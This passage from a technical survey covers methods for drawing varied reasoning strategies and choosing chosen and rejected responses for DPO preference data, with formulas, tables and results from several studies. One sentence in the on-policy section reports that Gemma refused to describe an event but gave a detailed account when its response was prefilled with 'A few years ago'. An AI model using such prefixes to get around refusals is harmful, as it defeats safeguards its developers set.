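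With one attempt per problem, the two trained models performed about equally well. With sixteen attempts, the model trained on three solutions solved 2.8 percentage points more problems on average across three benchmarks. Its responses also had a higher RPD. These results are indirect evidence about strategies, because a model can solve more problems without using new strategies. RPD was also used both to select the training solutions and to measure the outcome, and the two sets of training data contained different problems.

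A model trained on one solution per problem can still learn several strategies. If 10% of the training problems of a certain type come with strategy B, a model that imitates the data well should use B about 10% of the time on new problems of that type. Its range of strategies narrows if nearly all examples of a type use the same one, or if it sees a few examples so often that it memorizes them. Adding more solutions per problem doesn't guarantee variety either. OpenThought3 has sixteen per problem, yet for most of the problems that Ju and colleagues examined, the solutions used only one strategy.

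### Lost strategies and strategies that are not preferred

A strategy can be missing from a set of samples because the model can't carry it out, or because it can but rarely starts it. Hou and Tang call alternatives "lost" if the model can no longer produce them and "merely not preferred" if it can. More samples can recover only strategies that are merely not preferred.

To tell these apart, Hou and Tang added facts to a puzzle until only one chosen solution remained, and checked whether the model produced it. On puzzles with six solutions, three models gave the rarest solution in only 4% to 10% of responses without the added facts. With them, the models produced the chosen solution 95% to 100% of the time, whether it was common or rare. On logic puzzles in everyday language, all six models produced the other solutions about as reliably as the default when given such facts.

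A cue also makes the puzzle easier, so success with a cue doesn't prove that the model could have reached the solution without one. Hou and Tang therefore also asked four of the models for a different solution without adding any facts. By the second answer, the models had covered 56% to 75% of the solution sets. Together, these results are good evidence that most of the rare solutions were not lost. The evidence was weaker on tasks from public planning benchmarks. In meeting scheduling, only three of the six models clearly produced the other solutions about as reliably as the default.

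Developers can run a similar test on strategies by naming one in the prompt. If a model always solves the sum-and-product problem with the identity, the prompt can tell it to find x and y first (strategy B). If it succeeds, the model can carry out strategy B but rarely starts it in ordinary sampling. Lee and colleagues used a similar test in their screening, where a model tried out written plans. Drawing more samples from the smaller model would be unlikely to help on the 30 problems that passed only with the stronger model.

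### How many samples to draw

If a strategy has probability $q$ in each sample, the probability of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

| Probability per sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | Over 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% | 59 |
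| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 2,995 |

Sixteen samples are therefore enough to find most strategies with a 10% share, but they miss a strategy with a 5% share almost half the time. The LLM-jp-4 recipe draws only four responses per prompt, so it would miss a 5% strategy on about four prompts in five. For strategies with a share below 1%, prompting for the strategy or using another source of solutions is likely to be more efficient than drawing hundreds of samples.

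If the developer needs a correct example of the strategy, $q$ must be the probability that a sample both uses the strategy and is correct. Suppose a strategy makes up 5% of correct solutions and the model is right half the time. Then $q$ is 2.5%, and the chance of getting at least one correct example is 33% in 16 samples and 80% in 64.

A strategy's average share across prompts can also mislead. If a strategy has a 5% share on every prompt, it will appear at least once in 64 samples on 96% of them. If it has a 50% share on one prompt in ten and never appears on the rest, its average share is still 5%, but it will appear in 64 samples on only 10% of the prompts, and eight samples per prompt would have been almost as effective.

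Drawing more samples doesn't help if the developer picks the pair without regard to strategy. A strategy that appears in 5% of responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a randomly chosen pair, whether the pool contains four responses or 64. To benefit from a larger pool, the developer has to group the responses by strategy and keep the rare ones.

A trial on a few dozen prompts can show when to stop sampling. I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The probability that the next sample will use a new strategy is roughly the number of strategies seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If two strategies appear exactly once among 64 correct solutions, the next correct solution has about a 3% chance of using a new one. The real chance may be lower, because an LLM judge can mistake a reworded solution for a new strategy, which inflates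 the number of strategies seen once.

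## Getting strategies that plain sampling misses

A developer who knows which strategy is missing can name it in the prompt, as in the test that tells the model to find x and y first. But preference data usually covers thousands of prompts, and nobody has listed the strategies for each one. Researchers have therefore asked models to propose strategies, or changed the prompt without mentioning a strategy.

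### Naming a concept before solving

GuidedSampling, the method that Handa and colleagues proposed, separates choosing an idea from carrying it out:

1. The model names one concept, usually a theorem, that could help with the problem.
2. It reads the problem again together with its earlier concepts and names another. It stops at a set number or when it has no more useful ones to offer.
3. The developer divides the samples evenly among the concepts. With 100 samples and five concepts, the model answers 20 times with each concept in the prompt.

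On the problem of maximizing (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6), the number of responses that relied on the AM–GM inequality fell from 892 in 1,000 to 77. The table shows average results on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reported gain in pass@50 | Concepts, plain sampling | Concepts, GuidedSampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.8% | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 11.87% | 6.72 | 7.66 |
| HumanEval | 11.28% | 2.66 | 3.87 |
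| OlympiadBench | 3.08% | 3.25 | 3.81 |

MATH had the largest gain in solved problems but the smallest increase in concepts, so extra concepts can't explain most of that gain, though a more even spread over the same concepts might. The results also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Handa and colleagues used whichever number of concepts gave the best score.

GuidedSampling fails when the model produces few distinct concepts. Qwen2.5-3B produced only 1.13 per HumanEval problem and did worse than with plain sampling. When given concepts from Llama-3.2-3B, it did 3.65% better than with plain sampling. On CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions with no theorems to name, GuidedSampling lowered pass@50 by 3.28%.

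### Plain sampling with a looser cut-off

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) traced most of the reported gain to the settings used in the comparison. The original study drew its plain samples at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.5. At that top-p, a token with more than half the probability is the only one that can be sampled, so a 60/40 choice between two strategies would always go to the more likely one. Guided samples can still vary because a concept in the prompt can change which token is most likely.

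Labiad and colleagues reran GuidedSampling on the MATH-500 problems and compared it with plain sampling, using temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for both. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, pairing each size as the source of concepts with each size as the solver. In 24 of the 25 pairings, GuidedSampling's pass@50 was 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points lower than plain sampling's. In the other, it was 0.1 points higher.

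There are two objections to this test. The first is that the Qwen models generated only 1.0 to 1.7 concepts per problem, which gave the method little variety. Labiad and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B, which generated 3.18, and the method still scored lower than plain sampling (86.7% against 88.1%). The second objection is that plain sampling already solved 89% to 96% of the problems, which left little room for improvement.

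To create that room, the researchers kept only the MATH test problems that a solver had failed in all 100 attempts. On these, the original procedure beat plain sampling in 21 of 25 pairings, by up to 6.8 points. GuidedSampling seems to help on problems that a model almost never solves, but not on those it can already solve with reasonable settings. The rerun covered only mathematics, so the gains in code and science have not been tested against a looser cut-off. If the plain samples in Handa and colleagues' concept counts also used top-p 0.5, those counts understate what plain sampling can find.

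### Listing the concepts in one pass

Labiad and colleagues also changed the procedure by prompting the model to analyze the problem and then list up to ten specific concepts or techniques in a single response, without solving anything. On the same hard problems, this beat plain sampling in 22 of 25 pairings, by up to 9.7 points of pass@50. Concepts from a small model could also help a much larger one. Those from the 7B model raised the 32B model's score from 11.8% to 20.6%.

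That 11.8% also shows that "never solved" only means the model failed on these problems in one batch of attempts, not that it can't solve them. In a fresh batch, plain sampling solved 11% to 18% of them within 50 attempts, depending on the solver.

A longer list of concepts can still contain a single strategy. In one published example, a bag holds two red and two green beads. Three times, someone draws a bead and replaces it with a red one, and the problem is to find the probability that all the beads end up red. The listed concepts are a tree diagram, a step-by-step calculation of the transitions, and a Markov chain (a model of a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities). All three lead to the same sum, 1/16 + 3/32 + 1/8 = 9/32.

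### Training a model to suggest concepts

Labiad and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to write concept lists for Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights they left unchanged. For each training problem, the small model wrote eight lists. The large model then made 128 attempts per list, divided among its concepts, and the reward for a list was the success rate of its best concept.

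They tested the result on 1,000 new problems that the 32B model had failed on all 128 attempts. Every row below uses 128 fresh attempts per problem.

| Source of the hints | pass@128 |
|---|---|
| No hints | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, such as "work backwards" | 22.6% |
| The trained model's hints for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Untrained 32B model | 33.8% |
| Trained 7B model | 39.2% |

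Hints for the wrong problem helped a little, so some of the gain comes from varying the prompt, but most of it depends on hints that fit the problem. Hints from the trained model also raised Llama-3.3-70B's pass@128 from 26.2% to 34.3%, although the hint model had never trained with that solver.

Training takes a lot of computation because each problem requires 1,024 attempts, and a judge has to grade every one. At about seven minutes per step, the 200 training steps would take roughly a day. Once the model is trained, writing a list takes less than a quarter of the computation of one attempt by the 32B model.

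### How one good hint can raise pass@k

Like a change of temperature, hints can help a model solve more problems without adding a second strategy to any of them. Suppose $M$ hints share $k$ attempts equally, and an attempt with hint $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$. The probability of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{M}(1-p_j)^{k/M}.$$

Labiad and colleagues show that sampling with hints does better than plain sampling exactly when the average of $-\log(1-p_j)$ is greater than $-\log(1-p)$, where $p_j$ is the probability of success with hint $j$ and $p$ is the probability with plain sampling. One very good hint can be enough. Suppose plain sampling solves a problem 1% of the time, and 100 attempts are split evenly among ten hints. If nine hints never work and the tenth works 20% of the time, the chance of solving the problem at least once rises from 63% to 89%, but every correct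 solution comes from the same hint and may use the same strategy.

This could explain another of their results. When all 128 attempts used one randomly chosen concept from the trained model's list, pass@128 was 22.7%. Dividing the attempts among ten concepts raised it to 39.8%, while the success rate per attempt stayed between 2.2% and 2.4%. Different concepts may have led to different solutions, or ten concepts may have been more likely to include the one hint that worked.

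The trained model's hints also include more of the solution. One problem is to count the ways to give 25 identical balls to five jugglers who can each hold at most seven. The untrained model suggested sound techniques, such as inclusion–exclusion, but the solver failed with its hints. A hint from the trained model wrote out the polynomial 1 + x + … + x⁷ for one juggler and explained that its fifth power covers all five. Here the solver seems to have needed help setting up the problem more than it needed the name of another strategy.

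As direct evidence of variety, Labiad and colleagues report a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct responses from embeddings of the reasoning. The score rose from 50.4 with plain sampling to 73.0 with the trained model. But about 98% of the guided attempts were wrong, and they reported the score at the sensitivity setting where the methods differed most. Rewording can also raise the score, so the number of strategies among the correct solutions is still unknown.

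### Planning several outlines together

An outline describes an approach in a sentence or more, so it gives the solver more guidance than the name of a theorem. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) had one model write four outlines in a single pass and a second model write a solution for each. They repeated this until they had 64 solutions per problem. The solvers were the reasoning models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They used the corresponding base models as planners because reasoning models tended to choose one approach and start solving.

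Outlines from untrained planners raised pass@64 by up to 6.7 points across five mathematics benchmarks, and planners trained with reinforcement learning raised it by up to 13.4 points. But outlines from untrained planners can make individual attempts less accurate. On three years of AIME problems, the 4B planner's outlines lowered the 4B solver's accuracy per attempt from 37.2% to 31.6%, while pass@64 rose only from 65.6% to 66.7%.

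Wu and colleagues tried to count strategies by using GPT-5-mini to name the main concept in each solution and then group the concepts that relied on the same mathematics. Both kinds of planner increased the number of groups among 64 solutions. This count is better evidence than an embedding score, but it includes wrong solutions.

The score for correct solutions was the number of groups divided by the number of correct solutions. The trained planner scored highest, at 15.9%. This ratio is hard to interpret because a problem with exactly one correct solution scores 100%, so a method could raise its average by solving more problems once each, without finding two strategies for any of them.

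The solver doesn't always follow its outline, either. GPT-5-mini gave the solutions about 70% of the maximum score for how closely they followed the outlines. In one example, the solver ignored the outline's suggestion to treat a token game as a graph problem. Developers should therefore group the finished solutions rather than the outlines.

### Varying the prompt without naming a strategy

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference*, tested DivSampling, a set of simpler changes to the prompt. Before each attempt, they added a role such as "mentor", a general instruction, or a passage from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". Other versions reworded the question or added an idea from a model.

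On HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 20.5% of the problems within ten attempts using the plain prompt, 31.5% with roles, 30.5% with instructions and 31.0% with the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". The poem contains no programming strategies, so these gains probably come from simply changing the prompt.

As with GuidedSampling, the choice of temperature matters. Wang and colleagues used 0.2 for mathematics, a setting at which plain samples vary little. The fairest comparison is their sweep from 0 to 1.2 on APPS, a set of competition programming problems. With each method at its best temperature, adding roles improved pass@10 by 15.9% relative to plain sampling. At a single temperature, the largest gain from such additions was 53.7%.

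Ideas generated by a model can also repeat one strategy. For a problem about Ruby's and Sam's ages, one published idea uses R and S for the two ages and substitutes one equation into the other. Another uses x for Sam's age from the start and solves the same equation. The study measured how similar the responses' text was, not how similar their strategies were, so it can't show how often this happened.

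Shuffling the prompt has stronger evidence behind it, but only for puzzles and planning tasks. Hou and Tang had found that a model's usual answer to a puzzle is often the first one that an ordered search would reach. They therefore changed the order for each request in one of two ways:

- They relabeled the values at random and shuffled the facts, then translated the answers back to the original labels.
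- They left the puzzle alone but told the model to try the options in a random order, which they wrote into the prompt.

Hou and Tang measured breadth, which is the effective number of solutions as a percentage of all valid solutions. The two methods raised it by 11 to 49 points on two kinds of logic puzzle. In 21 of 22 tests, any drop in the share of valid answers stayed within the limits they had set. Asking the model to choose a valid solution at random changed breadth by only −3 to +2 points on the main task.

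Shuffling the prompt text didn't broaden the answers to calendar problems, because most models choose the earliest possible time regardless of the order in which the meetings are listed. Giving the model a random order of times to try broadened the answers by 14 to 53 points, but it reduced the number of valid answers too much in four of the six models. These results, including those for puzzles, measure variety in final answers rather than in strategies. An algebra problem has fewer lists to shuffle, and swapping the order of x + y = 10 and xy = 21 seems unlikely to produce a new strategy.

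### Asking for several answers at once

A developer can also ask the model for several answers in one response. In Verbalized Sampling, the model writes five candidate answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one according to those probabilities. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer in ordinary sampling.

Hou and Tang tested this as a baseline. On their main puzzle task, shuffling the prompt produced 23 to 24 points more breadth in each of three models. On logic puzzles in everyday language, it was clearly better for only two of four models. They also tried asking for every solution and then a random choice among them. This raised one model's breadth by 24 points but lowered its validity by 20.5 points, and it lowered another model's breadth by 10 points.

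When a model lists several reasoning paths in one response, the second solution may also reuse a result from the first or begin with "alternatively", so it doesn't work as a separate response. It is safer to ask for a list of strategies and then request each solution separately.

### Mixing models

D'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining responses from two models covered more solution modes than using either model alone, because different models converged on different answers. The gain depends on how much the models differ in the strategies they use. Suppose one model uses strategy A in 90% of its correct solutions and B in the rest, and another does the reverse. Each model alone has a PCMD of 0.18, and an equal mixture has 0.50. If both models use A in 90% of their correct solutions and B in the rest, the mixture's PCMD stays at 0.18.

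The second case may be common, since the most frequent answers to puzzles were mostly the same across the models that Hou and Tang tested. A developer can check this by grouping both models' solutions to a few dozen prompts before paying for a full run.

Two models also differ in style, so a pair with one response from each differs in writing as well as strategy. Taking only the concepts from the second model avoids part of this problem, because the policy still writes every solution.

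### Removing the hint before making a pair

Hints create a problem for preference pairs because the model writes the response with the hint in its prompt, but DPO normally scores that response given the plain prompt. The pair may then train the model on a response it would hardly ever write without the hint.

The response can also refer to the hint. Wu and colleagues show a solution to a geometry problem that contains the words "The solution outline suggests using geometric transformations", which make no sense without the outline. If only the chosen responses contain such phrases, the model can learn to prefer the phrases. Labiad and colleagues found that only 0.44% of their trained model's concepts gave away the final answer, but this figure doesn't measure whether the solutions mention the hints.

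A sensible precaution, though an untested one, is to remove the hint and recompute the response's likelihood. This takes one pass through the model with each version of the prompt and no new sampling. For hint $h$ and the token $y_t$ at position $t$, the difference is

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,h,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. The sum of these differences shows how much likelier the hint made the whole response. The developer should calculate it at temperature 1 without a top-p cut-off, since a cut-off can reduce a token's probability to zero.

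Averaging over the response can hide a large change at a single token. Suppose the token that opens strategy B has a probability of 90% with the hint and 0.1% without it, and each of the other 299 tokens has the same probability either way. The log-probability difference at that token is 6.8, but the average is only 0.02. This pattern is good, because the hint changed the choice of strategy and the model could carry out the rest unaided. Large differences throughout the text suggest that the model kept relying on the hint.

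The check then has three steps:

1. Search the response for words such as "hint", "outline" or "as suggested", and discard or rewrite any response that refers to missing text.
2. Compare its average log-likelihood under the plain prompt with that of ordinary samples for the same problem.
3. Look at where the large differences fall. If they continue after the opening, keep only the opening sentence and let the model finish the solution from the plain prompt.

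The developer should check a rewritten response again for both correctness and likelihood. Where possible, the developer should also produce the chosen and rejected responses in the same way, so that traces of a hint don't correlate with the labels.

### Choosing a method

Before using any of these methods, the developer should sample again at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95, or at the model's recommended settings. The budgets below are rough guides, and the evidence for the harder problems comes almost entirely from mathematics.

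| What plain sampling gives | About 16 samples per prompt | 64 or more samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct answers with one strategy | Name a known alternative in the prompt | List concepts in one pass, then group the correct solutions |
| Some correct answers | Write four outlines and sample four solutions for each | Use up to ten concepts, and drop those that never succeed |
| No correct answers in about 100 attempts | Draw more samples, with concepts from a larger model | Use ten concepts, and train a concept model if there are thousands of such prompts |
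| No correct answers even with a named strategy | Get solutions from a stronger model | Get solutions from a stronger model |
| One repeated answer to a puzzle with several | Shuffle the lists in the prompt | Shuffle, and add a second model with different favorites |

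## Choosing the chosen and rejected responses

After scoring a pool of responses, a developer uses a selection rule to choose which two become a pair. Most rules are based only on correctness or a quality score, so whether the two responses use the same strategy or different ones is left to chance.

### Correct against wrong

The simplest rule pairs a correct answer with a wrong one. In an early application to reasoning, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used it to train Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K word problems over four rounds. Each round had four steps:

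1. The current model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and an answer key split them into correct and wrong.
2. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct set, so that it was never empty.
3. They went through the two sets in parallel to form ten pairs, returning to the start of a set when it ran out. They dropped problems with no wrong solutions.
4. They trained the model on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs and used the new model in the next round.

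If a problem has only three wrong solutions, each one appears in three or four of its ten pairs. If the model never solved the problem, the human solution is the chosen response in all ten. The two responses in each of those pairs differ in whether a person or the model wrote them, as well as in correctness.

Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so new samples from the improved model helped more than extra pairs from the old one. Pang and colleagues also added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Without this term, accuracy after one round was 61.8% instead of 73.1%. However, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that a similar term made its models worse, so the benefit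 depends on the set-up.

Pang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the last two. They raised it hoping to get enough wrong answers as the model made fewer mistakes, and they don't mention more varied reasoning as a reason. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, there is a 21% chance that all 30 samples are correct and the problem yields no pairs. At a 99% success rate, the chance is 74%. Lou, Wang and An (2024), in *Mars-PO*, also raised the temperature to get enough wrong answers, from 0.8 to 1.2 after the first round.

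### Best against worst

When responses are scored rather than marked right or wrong, the standard method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether this method works better with more responses to choose from. They drew between 5 and 200 responses per prompt at temperature 0.8, scored them with a reward model, and trained four models with DPO. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

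Performance did not improve steadily with larger pools, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. To find a better rule, Xiao and colleagues took seven responses from each pool of 200: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below it. Seven responses form 21 kinds of pair, and the researchers trained each of four starting models on each kind, producing 84 models.

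In most cases, the best pairs had a chosen response near μ + 2σ and a rejected response near μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave a win rate of 48.18%, about three points higher than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairs with a chosen response near μ + 2σ and a rejected one near μ + σ gave only 34.63%. Highest–lowest pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting. Another possible reason is that the model rarely produces a response as bad as the worst of 200, so learning to avoid it changes little.

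For everyday use, they recommend taking the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one and the highest-scoring of the whole pool as the chosen one. With this rule, larger pools did improve the models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200 samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only 1.16σ below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages about 2.75σ below. The rule's success suggests that avoiding extreme failures matters more than matching μ − 2σ exactly.

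These results come from general chat prompts. On a mathematics problem, a large score gap could reflect a different strategy, a clearer explanation or an arithmetic mistake, and the rule treats all three alike.

### Unusual good answers against typical poor ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) adds rarity to the selection rule. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build each pair as follows:

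1. Sample a pool of responses and score them.
2. Set a threshold ρ, which is a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Responses within ρ of the top form the chosen set, and those within ρ of the bottom form the rejected set.
3. Take the most unusual response from the chosen set and the most typical one from the rejected set.

If scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 25%, the chosen response can score anywhere from 8 to 10, and the rejected one anywhere from 2 to 4. When ρ is zero, the rule is the same as pairing the best response with the worst. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of an unusual response: one with a low probability under the model, one with uncommon words, and one that an LLM judge picked as the most different.

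In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a random person with a first name, a home city and a job. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO increased the variety of these attributes by up to 30.07% over the original model and by up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO on fresh samples. Raising the temperature instead of using DivPO sharply reduced quality. In a second task, listing five keywords for a story, DivPO increased variety by up to 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

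Neither task involves reasoning. In the sum-and-product problem, a reworded strategy A could count as more unusual than a plainly worded strategy B under the first two definitions. A developer could avoid this by taking the chosen response from the smallest group of correct solutions and the rejected one from the largest group of wrong ones. But if most solutions use A, nearly every pair would have B as the chosen response and a failed attempt at A as the rejected one.

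### Testing the temperature by training on the pairs

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared sampling temperatures by training Gemma-2-9B on the pairs produced at each temperature. In their method, a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response and the policy writes the rest. They sampled five responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. The consistency score in the table is close to 1 when the text resembles what the policy would normally write.

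| Temperature | Length-controlled win rate | Reward margin | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.9% | 0.0148 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 71.9% | 0.0153 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 72.4% | 0.0157 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 70.6% | 0.0162 | 0.86 |

Here the reward margin is the gap between the two responses' reward-model scores. The average reward stayed at about 0.150 throughout. Wang and colleagues conclude that low temperatures make the responses too similar to learn from, while high temperatures move them too far from the policy. This is plausible, but the win rates differ by less than two points. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the peak at temperature 0.7 could be chance.

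Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, studied the temperature of the rejected response. They borrowed the idea of a hard negative from search engines, where it means a wrong result that is difficult to tell from a right one. On GSM8K, they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with four kinds of rejected response. From easiest to hardest, these were:

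- an answer to an unrelated prompt
- an answer to a different GSM8K problem
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1.0
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

Harder rejected responses produced more accurate models. In a separate test on chat prompts, lowering the temperature also helped Gemma-2-2B until about 0.9, below which the chosen and rejected responses became hard to tell apart and the results got worse. For Mistral-7B, the results got worse below about 1.0. However, Jin and colleagues used 0.8 for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B in their main experiments, which had ten responses per prompt and different loss functions. The best temperature therefore depends on the rest of the training setup as well as on the model.

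These results suggest a drawback to raising the temperature to get more wrong answers, since the extra ones may be easier to recognize. Drawing more samples at the lower temperature avoids this. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, doubling the samples from 30 to 60 cuts the chance of finding no wrong answer from 21% to 5%.

Another option is to raise the temperature only while the model plans. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) samples a statement of intent before the response and gives each its own temperature. In its DPO experiments on general instructions, a higher temperature for the intent gave higher rewards at the same level of diversity. On another benchmark, the higher intent temperature made no difference.

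None of these experiments counted strategies. Wang and colleagues take the wider reward margin as a sign of diversity, and *Intent Factored Generation* uses Self-BLEU, which measures wording. *Macro* counted distinct text edits in its sweep from 0.7 to 1.5 but didn't train a model at each setting.

### How often a random pair crosses strategies

Suppose a model attempts strategy A 90% of the time and strategy B 10% of the time, and both succeed in half of their attempts. A pool of 20 responses with exactly these shares contains ten correct and ten wrong responses. In each group of ten, nine use A and one uses B. The pool offers 100 possible correct–wrong pairs:

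| Chosen | Rejected | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct A | Wrong A | 81 |
| Correct A | Wrong B | 9 |
| Correct B | Wrong A | 9 |
| Correct B | Wrong B | 1 |

A random pair therefore crosses strategies 18% of the time. More generally, if strategy $c$ has share $q_c$ among correct responses and $r_c$ among wrong ones, the probability is

$$P(\text{cross}) = 1-\sum_c q_c r_c.$$

When every strategy succeeds equally often, the two sets of shares are the same, and this probability equals PCMD. In that case, as many cross-strategy pairs favor A as favor B.

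Unequal success rates upset this balance. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B only 40%, a correct A response is chosen over a wrong B response in about 24% of all pairs, and a correct B response is chosen over a wrong A response in only 4%. In these pairs, A is chosen six times as often as B, even though the developer never compared the strategies.

### Selecting the mix on purpose

To control this mix, a developer has to group the wrong responses, as well as the correct ones, by the strategy each one attempted. The developer can then form same-strategy pairs by taking a correct and a wrong response from one group, ideally two that are similar up to the mistake, and cross-strategy pairs by taking them from different groups. If the labels shouldn't favor either strategy, the data should contain as many pairs with a correct A response and a wrong B response as pairs with the reverse.

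The number of samples is usually the limit. The table shows how often a pool contains both responses needed for each kind of pair, under the 90/10 model with a 50% success rate.

| Pair | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct A, wrong A | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Correct B, wrong A | 33% | 56% | 96% |
| Correct A, wrong B | 33% | 56% | 96% |
| Correct B, wrong B | 10% | 31% | 93% |

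Pairs that contrast good and bad uses of the rare strategy are the hardest to find. A developer can create them by cutting a correct solution just after it sets up that strategy and sampling new continuations until one fails. The developer must then check that the failed continuation didn't switch to another strategy.

Choosing rejected responses that show a particular failure can make that failure less common, at least on a simpler task. The models in *Macro* had to edit a text but sometimes returned it unchanged. Whenever a pool contained an unchanged copy, the researchers made it the rejected response. Training on the resulting pairs reduced the rate of such copies by an average of 58%, compared with 20% for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

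### When the real difference is length or style

The chosen and rejected responses in a pair can differ in unintended ways. If strategy B takes twice as many lines as strategy A, choosing B over A also means choosing the longer response. A reward model or LLM judge that favors long answers will also tend to choose the longer response when both use the same strategy.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of DPO raised Gemma-2-2B's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 16.3 points, from 38.26% to 54.60%, but its length-controlled win rate by only 5.0 points. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from longer answers.

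Length also complicates Xiao and colleagues' comparison with an earlier DPO model, which was trained on best–worst pairs from five samples. Their rule, with 400 samples, raised the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 50.2%, but the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.2% to 49.1%.

A developer can check for length bias before training by trying to predict the labels from length alone. If the longer response is the chosen one in 80% of pairs, the model can fit most of the labels by preferring longer responses, without learning anything about the problem. The simplest remedy is to select pairs so that the chosen response is longer in about half of the same-strategy pairs and about half of the cross-strategy pairs. The same check works for headings, bullet points and stock phrases. It also works for sampling temperature, since most of the rejected responses in a mixed-temperature pool may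 come from the higher-temperature samples.

### Responses from the policy or from another source

A response is on-policy if the policy itself generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or an older version of the policy. On-policy responses contain the policy's own mistakes, in text it is likely to generate again. Off-policy responses can be better than anything the policy generates, and can use strategies that it can't carry out.

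Wang and colleagues use the consistency score to measure how far a response departs from the policy. If $\pi_t(v)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and the response has $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the score is

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_t(y_t)}{\sum_v \pi_t(v)^2}\right).$$

The sum in the denominator is the average probability of a token drawn from the policy, so the policy's own text scores close to 1. If the policy starts strategy A with one token 90% of the time and strategy B with another token 10% of the time, the fraction is 1.10 for A's token and 0.12 for B's. Averaged over a 300-token response, choosing B lowers the score by less than 1%. A response that uses a rare strategy therefore still counts as on-policy if it is in the policy's own words. A response in another model's words may not, even if the policy often uses the same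 strategy.

Wang and colleagues compared four sources of responses for training Gemma-2-9B with DPO. The stronger model was Qwen2.5-72B.

| Source of both responses | Average reward | Consistency | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Qwen's responses, rewritten by Gemma | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% |
| Qwen's first few tokens, continued by Gemma | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

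Training Gemma on Qwen's responses produced a worse model than training it on its own responses, even though Qwen's had higher rewards. Responses from two other strong models also gave worse results than Gemma's own, in one case by 11 points. But a version of Mistral-7B that had received only supervised fine-tuning improved more with Qwen's responses than with its own. Off-policy pairs may therefore be more useful early in training, when the policy's own answers are poor.

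The best results came from prefixes of two to ten tokens. In one example, Gemma had refused to describe a specific event but gave a detailed account when its response began with "A few years ago". A short opening can change the content of a response while leaving most of the text on-policy. The same technique might introduce a missing reasoning strategy, although Wang and colleagues didn't test it on reasoning problems.

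In mathematics, Lou and colleagues combined the two sources. They collected correct solutions from three models, kept those that a reward model scored highest, and paired them with each model's own wrong solutions. After one round, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 50.38% to 55.48%. Training it only on pairs of its own solutions lowered accuracy to 42.48%, or to 43.08% with the extra loss term that Pang and colleagues used.

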